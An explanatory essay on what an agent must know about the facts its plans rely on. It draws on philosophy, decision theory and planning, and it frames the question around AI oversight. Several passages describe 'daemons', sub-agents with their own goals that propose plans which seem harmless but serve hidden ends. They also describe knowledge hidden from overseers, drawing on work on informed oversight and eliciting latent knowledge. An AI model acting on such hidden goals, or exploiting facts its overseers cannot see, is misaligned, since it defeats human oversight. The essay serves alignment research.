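# What an agent must know about the facts its plans rely on

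## What is the problem with relying on a fact one does not know?

A plan is a course of action, possibly conditional on later observations, that an agent chooses because it expects the plan to reach a goal. Whether it does depends on facts, and agents often act without knowing them. For example, a patient takes a drug without knowing how it works, and a driver follows her satnav around a traffic jam she never hears about. Philosophers of knowledge and computer scientists who work on planning and on the resources computation requires have studied such cases. Since about 2016, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have worried about a version of the problem within a single system, where one part may have computed something that the rest of the system and the people supervising it have not.

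Suppose a furniture importer hires an adviser to plan its autumn shipments. The southern port is cheaper and is the usual choice, but the adviser recommends the northern one without giving reasons. In October the dockers at the southern port go on strike. Rival firms have containers stuck offshore for three weeks, while the importer's sofas arrive on time. The adviser had known since the spring that the dockers' contract would run out on 30 September and that talks on a new one had collapsed, but nobody at the firm knew this.

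A plan depends on a fact if the choice of the plan, or its success, would have been different had the fact not held. The firm's plan depended in this sense on the contract having lapsed, because the adviser would have picked the southern port if a new contract had been in place. But the firm did not know about the contract. If a colleague had asked the director why the firm chose the northern port, she could have said only that the adviser recommended it. The story so far leaves open whether the firm could easily have found the fact in what it already held. Suppose that the adviser's report came with a 300-page appendix, and that page 212 gave the date on which the contract ran out. A clerk could have found the date in a minute by searching the text, if anyone had thought to search. Now suppose that the adviser had encrypted the same appendix and kept the key. The firm would in a sense hold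 the same pages, but no clerk could read them.

The firm's ignorance does little harm as long as the adviser wants what the firm wants. But his brother-in-law might rent out warehouses at the northern port. Then, even though the strike was real and the advice was good, the director cannot tell how much of the plan is a response to the strike and how much is there to benefit the brother-in-law. For instance, she cannot tell whether the clause committing the firm to two years of storage there helps deliver sofas on time.

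### Agents, parts and daemons

In *Planning Agents*, Pollock defines agents as entities that act upon the world, and considers the ability to make and execute plans the essence of a rational agent. By that standard, a firm or a chess program can be an agent. Agents have parts, such as a firm's departments or a program's subroutines, and a part can hold information that the agent as a whole never reports. Who knows what therefore depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. If the adviser counts as part of the firm, the firm contained the knowledge of the coming strike, even though no director could have stated it.

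An overseer is a person or system that judges another system's proposed actions, as the director does when she approves the shipping plan. Hidden knowledge is knowledge that shapes a system's plans but is not available to the overseer, or to the part of the system that evaluates those plans.

Some parts of an agent may have goals of their own. Alignment theory calls these parts *daemons*. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains them as a result of optimisation pressure, the repeated selection of whatever scores best by some standard. Enough pressure on a flexible enough system can turn that system into an optimiser, which then searches for good options by a standard of its own. For example, natural selection selected DNA for success at making copies, and the DNA came to build brains, which developed goals that at first supported reproduction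 but later often did not. On Arbital's usage, humans are therefore daemons of natural selection. For an agent with parts, a daemon can be defined more narrowly as a part that itself optimises for a goal other than the agent's.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how ordinary delegation could produce something like this. An agent that wants to save the world sets up a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent then suggests plans that seem only to make money but destroy the world to make more of it. Such a sub-agent may also arise by accident, in any search through a space rich enough to contain agents. Arbital lists several conditions that would rule out daemons, including pressure too weak to produce any and an AI that creates only sub-agents that share all its goals.

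### Empirical and logical facts

The date the dockers' contract ran out is an empirical fact, which an agent can learn only by looking or by hearing from someone who looked. Computation or proof alone can settle a logical fact, such as whether 1,591 is prime, so an agent doesn't know one only when it hasn't done enough computing.

The adviser might instead have known a fact of the logical kind. Suppose that the firm delivers from one depot to forty shops and wants the shortest round trip. It has every distance on file, and these distances determine the answer, so it has nothing left to observe. But there are about $4 \times 10^{47}$ possible routes, far too many to try one by one. The adviser has software that finds the shortest without trying them all, and he gives the firm the list of stops. The firm then saves fuel every day because of a fact that followed from its own records but that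 nobody there could have derived by hand.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the distinction with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, which is an empirical question, but for any given game he knows which button presses would produce which pictures. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is smaller than it, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it in her head or work out all its consequences. Most theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei, but anyone who has ever needed an adviser is in Emmy's position.

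### Logical omniscience

Standard decision theory handles empirical ignorance well. The agent assigns a probability $P(s)$ to each possible state $s$ of the world and a utility $U(a,s)$ to the result of taking action $a$ in that state, then picks the action with the highest value of $\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$. The probabilities are the agent's own, so perfect rationality does not require omniscience, as Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A firm that assigns a low probability to a strike and ships through the southern port has made no mistake, even if the strike happens.

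The theory has no similar place for logical ignorance. It requires the agent to give every provable truth probability 1, and it assumes that calculation takes no time or effort. An ideal agent that had the distances between the forty shops on file would therefore know the shortest round. The assumption that an agent knows all the logical consequences of the facts it knows is called *logical omniscience*. It enters formal theories of knowledge through rules that seem harmless, such as "if you know P and you know Q, then you know P and Q". If there is no limit on how often the agent may apply such rules, it ends up knowing every theorem that follows from what it started with.

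No human being comes close to logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one knows. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes that he can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. He also repeats the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's argument that if people were logically omniscient, they could never gain anything by thinking over facts they already had, which is most of what philosophers do.

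*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between two options. One pays the value, 0 or 1, of the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. The standard theory recommends only that the agent calculate the digit, then take the first option if it is 1 and the second if it is 0. Probably nobody can do this calculation. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, the first option is worth 0.5 to a real agent, who should take the certain 0.6. An agent that could learn the digit without effort before choosing would expect $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, so knowing the digit is worth 0.2. Because the standard theory assumes that computation takes no time or resources, it gives no guidance about when a calculation is worth doing.

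Suppose an adviser with an impossibly fast computer did know the digit, and told the agent to take the first option. An agent that trusted him could infer that the digit was 1, because only that would make the first option better. So some plans reveal the facts they rely on. The shipping plan revealed much less, because there are many reasons to avoid a port.

Logical omniscience is unrealistic, and in some decisions it is impossible for a rational agent. Oesterheld and his co-authors describe a choice between a safe option that pays 1/2 and a second option that pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows which it will pick. If it knows it will pick the safe option, the second option is worth 1, so it should pick that instead. If it knows it will pick the second option, that option is worth 0, so it should pick the safe one. Either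 way, a rational agent would do what it knew it would not do, which is a contradiction. They call the example extreme and unrealistic, but the same features are present whenever rational agents try to predict one another.

Some theories do without the assumption, but they guarantee less. Oesterheld and colleagues propose one in which an agent faces a series of decisions. It keeps testing rules for choosing that take little computation and predict a higher reward than it expects to get, and it follows those whose predictions hold up. If remote digits of π look random to anyone with limited computing power, such an agent learns in the long run to treat them as coin tosses, but it may not do so at first. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) describes a complete decision theory that accounts for the resources that reasoning uses as a goal not yet reached.

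Assuming logical omniscience also makes the importer's predicament hard to see. If an agent already knows everything that follows from its information, no part of it, whether a department or a daemon, can work something out before the agent knows it. Nobody needs to ask whether the agent knows a fact that follows from its data, or how much work it would take to find out. Once each inference takes work, one part of a system may make an inference whose result never reaches the other parts.

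### The simple-knowledge claim

If an agent is not omniscient, it is hard to say what it does know. Aaronson rejects the easiest repair, which treats a person's knowledge as a list of the true sentences she knows, because it doesn't explain how or why she knows them. In an example he takes from Stalnaker, many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for instance by working out $40^2 - 3^2$, but far fewer can quickly give the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. It is unclear whether someone who can confirm the product but cannot find the factors knows what the factors are. Aaronson is inclined to treat much of knowledge as having a method that answers questions of some form in a reasonable amount of time.

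A *readout* is a program that takes an agent's internal state and returns an answer to a question about the world or about mathematics. An agent has *low-complexity knowledge* of a fact when a short and fast readout can recover the fact from the agent's state. The readout must be short because a long one could contain the answer itself, and fast because a slow one could work out a logical fact from scratch.

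The *simple-knowledge claim* is then that if an agent's plan depends on a fact, the agent has low-complexity knowledge of that fact. The name and wording are this reference's own.

The claim is plainly false if it covers every fact a plan's success depends on. The importer's success also depended on no storm closing the northern port in October, which nobody could have known in the spring. The claim could be true only for facts that influenced the choice of plan. It seems reasonable that whoever used such a fact must at some point have had it in a usable form. The adviser, for example, did not plan from the enciphered appendix. It is much less clear that this holds for every planner, particularly one that nobody designed by hand.

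If the claim were true, an inspection that takes little computation could in principle find any fact a plan relies on. The director would not have to be as clever as the adviser or repeat his work. She would still have to find the right readout and think of the right question, and neither is trivial. If the claim is false, facts could guide a system's actions even though no such inspection would find them, and a daemon could exploit those facts.

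Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has explored a related intuition about circuits, the networks of logic gates that compute a fixed function. *Open question* starts from the thought that when a daemon solves a problem, a smaller circuit inside the larger one does the cognitive work. Perhaps that work could be done without the daemon, in which case the smallest circuit for a task would contain no daemon. Christiano leaves this unsettled and thinks a refutation would be even more interesting than a proof.

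Proposals to have AI systems do alignment research have made the practical problem more pressing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of this research consists of tasks whose results are hard to judge, so AI systems are likely to make more systematic errors that go undetected than human researchers would. Existing oversight methods may not fix this.

### How the question arose

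In a December 2003 mailing-list post, Wei Dai raised an idea close to that of a daemon, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*. The question took roughly its present form in 2016 with the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an overseer may be unable to reward an agent correctly, even when the overseer is the smarter of the two, because the agent may have had thoughts that the overseer did not. On 11 February 2017, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, which used a model of a rocket designer to suggest that an ideal agent should have whatever logical facts its parts have. She partly retracted this on 23 February in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*. By early 2019 Christiano had published *Towards formalizing universality*,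 which defines ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answerer has this property if we would trust its answers over any beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to the computations it is compared with. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when its ordinary outputs do not reveal it.

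## When does a plan depend on a fact?

So far, we have said that a plan depends on a fact if either the choice of the plan or its success would have been different had the fact not held. One of these conditions can hold without the other, as in the importer's case. The choice of port depended on the dockers' contract having lapsed, but the plan's success did not. The northern port would have been open either way, and the sofas would have arrived on time even without a strike in the south.

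Choice and success therefore need separate accounts, and there are at least two other candidates. Perhaps a plan depends on a fact when every good argument that the plan will work uses the fact. Or perhaps dependence comes in degrees, measured by how much worse the chooser would do without the fact. The four accounts agree in simple cases but disagree about lucky guesses, backups and advisers with family connections.

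### Choice, and the trouble with "had it been composite"

On the choice account, a plan depends on a fact if the agent would have chosen differently had the fact been false. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano uses this idea as one of several ways to ascribe beliefs to a computation. Suppose a program C outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if 113,327 had not been prime. Christiano concludes that C "knows" that 113,327 is prime. If C only probably would have output 0, then perhaps it knows only that the number is probably prime. For example, a program that tries only divisors below 100 correctly rejects most non-prime numbers of this size but accepts 113,423, which is 101 × 1,123.

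One advantage of the account is that it depends only on what a program does, not on what it can report. It also seems to distinguish C from a program that outputs 1 for every number. That program also gives the right answer for 113,327, but nobody would say it knows anything about primes.

The difficulty lies in the words "had been composite". The alternative to an empirical fact is easy to describe. For example, the dockers sign in September, and everything before that stays the same. But 113,327 is prime. If it were composite, one of the 67 primes up to 331 would divide it, and none does. For instance, 7 times 16,189 is 113,323 and 7 times 16,190 is 113,330, so no whole number times 7 could equal 113,327, however different the world had been.

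In the standard theory of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional counts as true by default. Huang and Wen (2026) point out in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* that, on this theory, sick children in Afghanistan would have recovered if Hobbes had squared the circle. By the same rule, the program that always outputs 1 would have output 0 if 113,327 had been composite. The theory therefore makes every program depend on every mathematical truth, so it is useless for logical facts.

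Philosophers disagree about *counterpossibles*, which are conditionals with impossible antecedents. Some accept that all of them are true, while others hold that some are false and add impossible worlds to the theory to allow for this. Huang and Wen take the second approach, with a system that distinguishes worlds that break the laws of metaphysics, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, from worlds that break logic itself. Ordinary reasoning still works in the first kind of world, but in the second the system assigns a truth value to each sentence separately, so it can't be used to work out what a program would have done there.

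Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, offer a more practical method: choose what to hold fixed, change the fact of interest, and trace the consequences. Their example is a North American cicada with a 13-year life cycle. A 14-year cicada would coincide with predators whose cycles last 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, but a 13-year cicada coincides only with those whose cycles last 1 or 13. To ask what would have happened if 13 had the factors 2 and 6, they change multiplication so that 2 × 6 is 13 and keep all other products the same. Thirteen years then divide into two-year and six-year stretches, so more predators coincide with the cicadas and the 13-year cycle loses its advantage.

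Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, replies that a contradiction returns within a few steps. Under the altered multiplication, 2 × 6 = 13 and 6 = 2 × 3, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 13. But 3 × 4 = 12 and 4 = 2 × 2, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, and therefore 12 = 13. This derivation assumes that it doesn't matter how the factors are grouped. Baron and colleagues could give up that rule, but they would then lose another law of arithmetic. Kasirzadeh's broader complaint, that they have no clear way of saying which parts of arithmetic survive the change, would still stand.

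For Christiano's program, the answer depends on this choice. Suppose C works by dividing its input on an ordinary processor. If we alter arithmetic but hold the circuits fixed, every division still leaves a remainder and C outputs 1. If we let the circuits follow the altered arithmetic, C finds a factor and outputs 0. Baron and colleagues leave such choices to the asker's interests. That seems fine for explaining insects, but it is awkward for deciding whether an AI system relied on something.

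Decision theorists have met the same problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) recommends that an agent ask what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output, even when the procedure is deterministic and could not have had one. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 must both show 7,336, and under the theory the outputs of an agent and an accurate predictor of that agent must match in the same way. The paper concedes that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, but treats the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), however, expresses doubt that it is even meaningful to ask which laws of logic would break if the output were different. Christiano is also unsure that the idea can be made precise.

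The mathematicians' case suggests restricting who may ask the question. According to the LessWrong post *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*, a logical counterfactual is valid only while the reasoner does not know that its antecedent is false. Someone who hasn't tried any divisions can ask what would follow if 3,871 were prime without deriving absurdities, until she notices that 7 × 553 = 3,871. By this rule, an overseer who has not tested 113,327 may ask whether C would output 0 if the number turned out to be composite. That may be all she needs in practice, but it is strange for the dependence to disappear when she learns the fact.

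She could also avoid the conditional by running C on other numbers. C should output 0 on 113,321, which is 13 × 23 × 379. A program that outputs 1 for every number ending in 7 would also pass that test, though it would fail on 113,337, which is divisible by 3. Enough such tests would give her a good idea of the rule C follows. But if a programmer had typed in the answer for 113,327 by hand, she couldn't tell from these tests whether that answer had anything to do with primality.

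### Success

On the success account, a plan depends on a fact if the plan works only when the fact holds. The table gives examples from the importer's business, one for each combination of choice and success. The goal in each is to deliver the sofas on time.

| | The plan works only if the fact holds | The plan works either way |
|---|---|---|
| The planner would have chosen otherwise | The ship docks at berth 6, so the firm sends its lorries there | The dockers' contract has lapsed, so the firm uses the northern port |
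| The planner would have chosen the same | No storm closes the northern port in October | The containers are blue |

A logical fact can matter to success even if no one involved knows it, just as the absence of a storm can. For example, the cicadas' 13-year cycle works partly because 13 is prime, though the cicadas don't know this.

The top right cell matters more for oversight. The clause that commits the importer to two years of storage is there because the adviser's brother-in-law owns warehouses, but the sofas would arrive whoever owned the warehouses. If the director listed everything that had to be true for the sofas to arrive on time, she would not discover the brother-in-law's interest in the clause.

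### Backups and actual causes

Both accounts rest on what lawyers call the but-for test, by which an outcome depends on a fact if it would have been different without that fact. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. The test fails when a plan has a backup. Suppose the importer also pays a haulier to stand by and collect from any other berth if the firm's own lorries come back empty. The ship docks at berth 6, the lorries collect the sofas, and the haulier is not needed. If the ship had docked elsewhere, the haulier would have delivered the sofas on time, so by the but-for test the delivery did not depend on the ship docking at berth 6, even though the lorries collected the sofas there.

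The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation* that handles such cases. Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and whatever brought it about. Their definition describes a situation by variables, with equations for how each variable depends on the others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a simplified version. In this version, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an event $\varphi$ if both occurred, if changing $X$ while holding some set $W$ of other variables at its actual values would have prevented $\varphi$, and if $X = x$ has no superfluous parts.

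In the delivery example, let $B = 1$ if the ship docks at berth 6 and $R = 1$ if the haulier is standing by. The firm's lorries collect the sofas if the ship is there ($L = B$), the haulier collects them if he is ready and the lorries have failed ($H = R \wedge \neg L$), and the sofas arrive if either collects them ($D = L \vee H$). In fact $B$, $R$, $L$ and $D$ are 1 and $H$ is 0. If we change only $B$ to 0, $H$ becomes 1 and the sofas still arrive. But if we hold $H$ at its actual value of 0 and change $B$ to 0, $D$ becomes 0, so the ship's berth was a cause of the delivery. The haulier's readiness was not a cause, because the sofas still arrive when we change $R$ to 0, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

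Philosophers call this pattern *preemption*, because one route to the outcome cuts off another. In *overdetermination*, both routes are completed, as when lightning and a dropped match both set fire to a forest and either would have been enough to burn it down. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are a cause and each is part of it. Under his two earlier definitions with Pearl, each is a cause. The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. If they distinguish whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, then each is a cause under the 2015 definition too. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who includes such variables evidently cares how the fire started. An overseer usually cares how a plan worked, so she should include variables that distinguish the possible routes.

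The same method fixes the choice account. Suppose the director had a second report that also recommended the northern port, and would have opened it only if the adviser had recommended the southern one. The but-for test fails again, because she would have chosen the northern port even with a new dockers' contract. But if we hold fixed that she never opened the second report, a new contract would have changed her decision, so the lapse of the old one was a cause of her choice.

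Halpern admits that he knows no way to prove a definition of causation right, and hopes only to show that his is useful. It still gives odd results. In one of his examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. All three versions of his definition count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, although there would have been no poison without it. By the same reasoning, an adviser who created problems in order to solve them would get credit for the solutions. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in this tradition violate a principle that any such theory should satisfy. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes several refinements, including one that defines a cause as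 a necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome.

None of this makes logical facts easier to handle. Applying the definition to Christiano's program requires setting the variable "113,327 is prime" to false and working out what follows, which is the original problem.

### Justification

On the justification account, a plan depends on a fact if every good argument that the plan will work uses the fact. This account never requires us to suppose something impossible, because it concerns only arguments that exist. Suppose someone bets that nobody can arrange 113,327 coins in a full rectangle with at least two rows and two columns. She wins only because 113,327 is prime, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that the bet is safe without showing that the number is prime.

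What counts as using a fact is less clear. An argument could go through the 67 failed divisions and, without mentioning primes, conclude that no rectangle is possible. A reader could infer in one more step that the number is prime, so it seems fair to count the argument as using that fact. But if any number of further steps were allowed, every argument would count as using everything that follows from its premises, and the account would again imply logical omniscience. The account therefore needs to limit the work required to get from the argument to the fact, much as it limits readouts.

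What the argument for a plan has to show also affects whether the plan depends on a fact. One could argue that the northern port will deliver on time by citing its twenty years of reliable service, without mentioning the dockers. But arguing that it is a better choice than the cheaper southern port requires some reason to expect trouble at the southern port.

Justification also concerns only a plan's merits, not why anyone chose it. If someone drew the number 113,327 out of a hat and made the bet with the coins, her plan would depend on the number being prime, even though she had no idea whether it was. There is no good argument that the storage clause helps to deliver sofas. Read literally, the account therefore implies that the clause depends on every fact, since no good argument leaves any fact out. If we require at least one good argument, the clause depends on nothing, and the account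 again leaves out the brother-in-law.

### Value

The value account measures dependence by the loss in expected utility when the chooser is denied the fact. Suppose that one of eight lockers holds a prize worth 80, and that the chooser may open only one. If she knows which locker it is, she expects 80. If she doesn't, she expects $80/8 = 10$. Her plan's dependence on the location of the prize is therefore worth 70. In general, if $F$ is the answer to some question, its value is

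$$E\big[\max_a E[U(a)\mid F]\big]-\max_a E[U(a)],$$

the expected result of choosing the best action after learning the answer, minus the result of choosing the best action without it.

The losses from taking away facts one at a time need not sum to the loss from taking them all away. Suppose she learns the location through three hints, each of which halves the number of lockers left. Her expectation rises from 10 to 20, then 40, then 80, so the hints add 10, 20 and 40. Once she has all three, taking away any one lowers her expectation by 40. Those three losses sum to 120, which is more than the prize. If she instead has two notes that both name the locker, taking away one leaves her expectation unchanged, but taking away both lowers it by 70.

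This is the easiest account to apply to logical facts, because we only have to imagine someone who doesn't know the answer. Suppose the lockers are numbered 0 to 7 and the prize is in the locker whose number is the remainder when 113,327 is divided by 8. If we withhold the answer from the chooser, she can work it out in seconds and loses almost nothing. If the locker number took a century to compute, she would lose the full 70. The value of a logical fact therefore depends on how much computing the chooser can do, as it did with the remote digit of π.

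Taylor's rocket model in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* can be read as an example of a plan that depends on a fact. An agent wants a rocket that reaches Neptune, and simulates an alien civilisation to get a design. The civilisation observes a logical fact that the agent can't, so the agent accepts its design, which reaches Neptune but also serves the civilisation's goals. If the agent could observe the fact, it would ignore the civilisation's design and choose the one that best serves its own goals. Knowing the fact is worth the difference in value, to the agent, between the two rockets.

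Such values are normally not negative, since an agent can ignore what it learns. *Functional Decision Theory* treats this as a commonplace of economics, but describes an exception for agents that follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. A predictor puts \$1,000 in one transparent box, and puts \$1,000,000 in another only if she expects the agent to leave the \$1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An evidential agent that saw two full boxes would take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so the agent would pay to avoid seeing what the boxes contain.

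More often, a person's knowledge has negative value because the value is measured by someone else's utility. The adviser gains from knowing who owns the warehouses, but the importer would be better off if the adviser didn't know.

### Flint's test for knowledge

In the cases so far, we already knew which facts mattered. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, instead starts from a physical system and asks how one could tell that knowledge is accumulating inside it. He considers the proposal that knowledge is whatever precipitates effective, goal-directed action. In one of his examples, a computer looks for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. As the computer narrows down the satellite's position, it commits itself further and does worse if the satellite is elsewhere. Similarly, someone who learns to use a search engine does better in the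 actual world but worse in any world where search engines give false information.

Flint derives a test from this. A computer-driven go-kart with a camera approaches a right turn and prepares for it. At the last moment, we swap the right turn for a left one. The kart takes the left turn worse than it would have without the swap, and how much worse indicates how much it knew about the track. A kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally well with or without the swap, so by this test it knew nothing. This is true even if it records all its sensor data on a hard drive that it never consults.

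His counterexample is a ship that maps a coastline and then sinks before anyone has used the map. No action depended on the map, so the test detects no knowledge, yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen an accurate map. Flint concludes that the proposal isn't yet a definition of knowledge. It works better as a test of dependence, because it correctly finds that no plan depended on the map. The swap essentially turns the choice account into an experiment. It has the same limitation, since nobody can swap a prime number for a composite one and still have the same number.

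In a comment on Flint's post, John Wentworth suggests thinking of information as something that removes a constraint on action. An agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, but it must act the same way in any two states it cannot tell apart. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them alike. If he gets a paper whose symbols vary with the composition of the iron, and he can act on those symbols, the constraint disappears. In the locker example, the uninformed chooser has to open the same locker in all eight possible worlds, and lifting that constraint is worth exactly 70. This view also makes the sunken map easier to classify, because the map would have lifted a constraint for any sailor who could read it, whether or not he ever did. Scott Garrabrant's definition of knowledge as a kind of freedom is similar.

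### Which account to use

The choice account is the relevant one for hidden knowledge, with actual causation replacing the but-for test wherever there may be backups. It is the only one of the four accounts that reliably catches the dependence in the brother-in-law example, and the simple-knowledge claim has to be about this kind of dependence. The account handles logical facts poorly, so for those an overseer may have to rely on her own uncertainty or on tests with other inputs.

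The success account is better for working out what could go wrong with a plan, since it includes storms and other things nobody foresaw. If the overseer wants to check a plan on its merits, especially one that rests on mathematics, she should ask what every good argument for it has to use. The value account is for deciding how much effort to spend finding out a fact, or estimating how much an agent stands to lose by leaving it to an adviser.

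## Does acting on a fact require knowing it?

A plan's success can depend on facts that nobody knows, such as whether a storm will close a port. It is harder to see how a fact nobody knows could guide the choice of a plan. Planning theorists have asked what an agent must know to be able to carry out a plan, and epistemologists have asked what it must know for acting to be right. Their answers require the agent to know less than one might expect.

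### The locked safe

Designers of early planning programs assumed that the programs had complete knowledge of their situation. Robert Moore's *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980) illustrates the problem with this assumption using a locked safe. Anyone with working hands can physically dial the combination, which would open the safe, but someone who doesn't know the combination cannot open it by planning to "dial the combination".

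Moore proposes the general principle that using an action to reach a goal requires knowing which action it is. He thinks that simply adding "knows the combination" to the conditions for dialling would miss what this case has in common with others, such as needing to know someone's number to telephone him. The description "dial the combination" does not identify the action for someone who lacks the number, while anyone who can work a dial can follow the instruction "dial 11L-22R-33L".

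Let $K_A$ mean "agent $A$ knows that", and let $O(c)$ mean that dialling $c$ opens the safe. Anyone who understands safes knows that some combination works:

$$K_A\,\exists c\,O(c).$$

To open the safe, she needs there to be a combination that she knows to work:

$$\exists c\,K_A\,O(c).$$

Moore explains the difference with possible worlds. An agent knows something if it is true in every world compatible with what she knows. The first formula is true if some combination opens the safe in each of these worlds, even if the combination differs between them. The second is true only if the same combination opens it in all of them.

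Moore then defines what it is for an agent to be able to achieve a goal $G$ by an action described as $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{Can}(A,\alpha,G)\iff \exists x\,K_A\big(x=\alpha \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Res}(A,\alpha,G)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a specific action, and $\mathrm{Res}(A,\alpha,G)$ means that $A$ can perform $\alpha$ and that $G$ will be true afterwards. The agent must therefore know both which action to take and that it will work. A 1969 proposal by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes did not ensure that the agent knows the action will work. They suggested that anyone can dial his own idea of the combination, and that he can open the safe if his idea happens to be right. Moore objects that if the combination is 11L-22R-33L, anyone who can turn a dial can dial it, so their argument would imply that everyone can open the safe.

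Moore treats practised skills as physical conditions for acting, like being in the same room as the safe, rather than as knowledge. For example, someone might know all about musical notation and fingering but be unable to play the piano because she has never practised.

The definition also allows for ways of opening a safe without knowing the combination beforehand. If the combination consists of three numbers from 0 to 99, there are a million possibilities, and a burglar who tried one every ten seconds would open the safe within 116 days. He would always know which one to try next, and he would know from the start that one of them must work. He can choose this plan whatever the combination is, although the combination determines how long the plan takes.

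### Finding out along the way

Most plans involve learning something before they are finished. If someone has the combination on a piece of paper she hasn't read yet, she can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. Moore's rule for two steps in sequence is

$$\mathrm{Can}(A,(\alpha;\beta),G)\iff \mathrm{Can}\big(A,\alpha,\mathrm{Can}(A,\beta,G)\big).$$

In a two-step plan, the first step has to put the agent in a position to achieve the goal with the second. When she starts, she needs to know only what to do first and that she will then know what to do next. Similarly, if a plan says to send the lorries to berth 6 if the ship docks there and to berth 9 otherwise, the dispatcher must know where the ship is by the time the lorries leave.

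Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, treats a plan as a program that a robot would know from the start will achieve its goal. Bacchus and Petrick (1998), in *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge During Planning and During Execution*, draw two requirements from his work. The agent must know when planning that the plan will succeed, and it must know enough at each step to carry out that step. Someone who guesses that a safe's combination is 11L-22R-33L meets only the second requirement, because she knows what to dial but not that it will open the safe. Someone who plans to "dial the combination" without any way of finding it out meets only the first.

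What an agent knows when it plans can differ a great deal from what it knows when it acts. As Bacchus and Petrick point out, a program that plans to list the files in a directory knows only that it will learn their names when it lists them. Their system therefore keeps the facts an agent already knows separate from the values it will learn later. They add that an agent often can't prepare for everything it might find, because a plan with a branch for each possibility would be too large. It may have to act before it has a complete plan, and risk making the goal impossible to reach.

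Finding things out takes knowledge too. Someone who dips litmus paper into a solution and sees it turn red can conclude that the solution is acidic only if she knows that acid turns litmus red. She must also know that the paper has been in the solution. If she had walked in and found a red strip on the table, she would have learned nothing about the solution.

Moore's account is too strict about some plans of this kind. In *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*, Sardiña, De Giacomo and colleagues discuss an agent that wants to cut down a tree. It knows that some finite number of chops will bring the tree down, but not how many, and after each chop it can look to see whether the tree is still standing. It can succeed by chopping and looking until the tree falls. But on Moore's account, and on a related one that the paper examines, the agent does not know how to do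 this. The related account checks the plan one step at a time. After any number of chops, the tree could still be standing as far as the agent knows, so the account never rules out a tree that stands for ever. Sardiña and colleagues instead check the plan separately in each possible world. In each one, the tree falls after a definite number of chops, so the plan ends.

### Delegating to someone who knows

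Morgenstern (1987), in *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, considers what an agent must know to carry out a plan as well as to perform a single action. The distinction matters because other people may do some of the work. Suppose the importer's director wants a contract from the office safe, and only the office manager knows the combination. She can plan to have the manager open it. For this she has to know that there is a combination he knows to work,

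$$K_D\,\exists c\,K_M\,O(c),$$

where $D$ is the director and $M$ the manager. She must also know that he will open the safe if she asks. But she does not have to know the combination, either before or after he opens it.

The planner could instead ask the manager for the number and dial it herself. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has developed a formal theory of such communication, in which agents can tell one another about the world and about what any of them knows. If she asks the manager to open the safe, he still has to know the number, but she doesn't. Knowing that he can open the safe does not help her predict what else he will do once it is open.

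How much an agent needs to be told depends on what it can work out. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (2000) describes an agent that looks through a window to see which of two doors has treasure behind it. Its instructions are to pick a door and end up at the treasure. A smart agent thinks ahead and uses what it saw to pick the right door, but a simpler agent that does not think ahead needs an explicit instruction for each case. People likewise give a goal to someone they think can achieve it, and directions to someone who couldn't achieve it alone.

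### Knowledge as freedom

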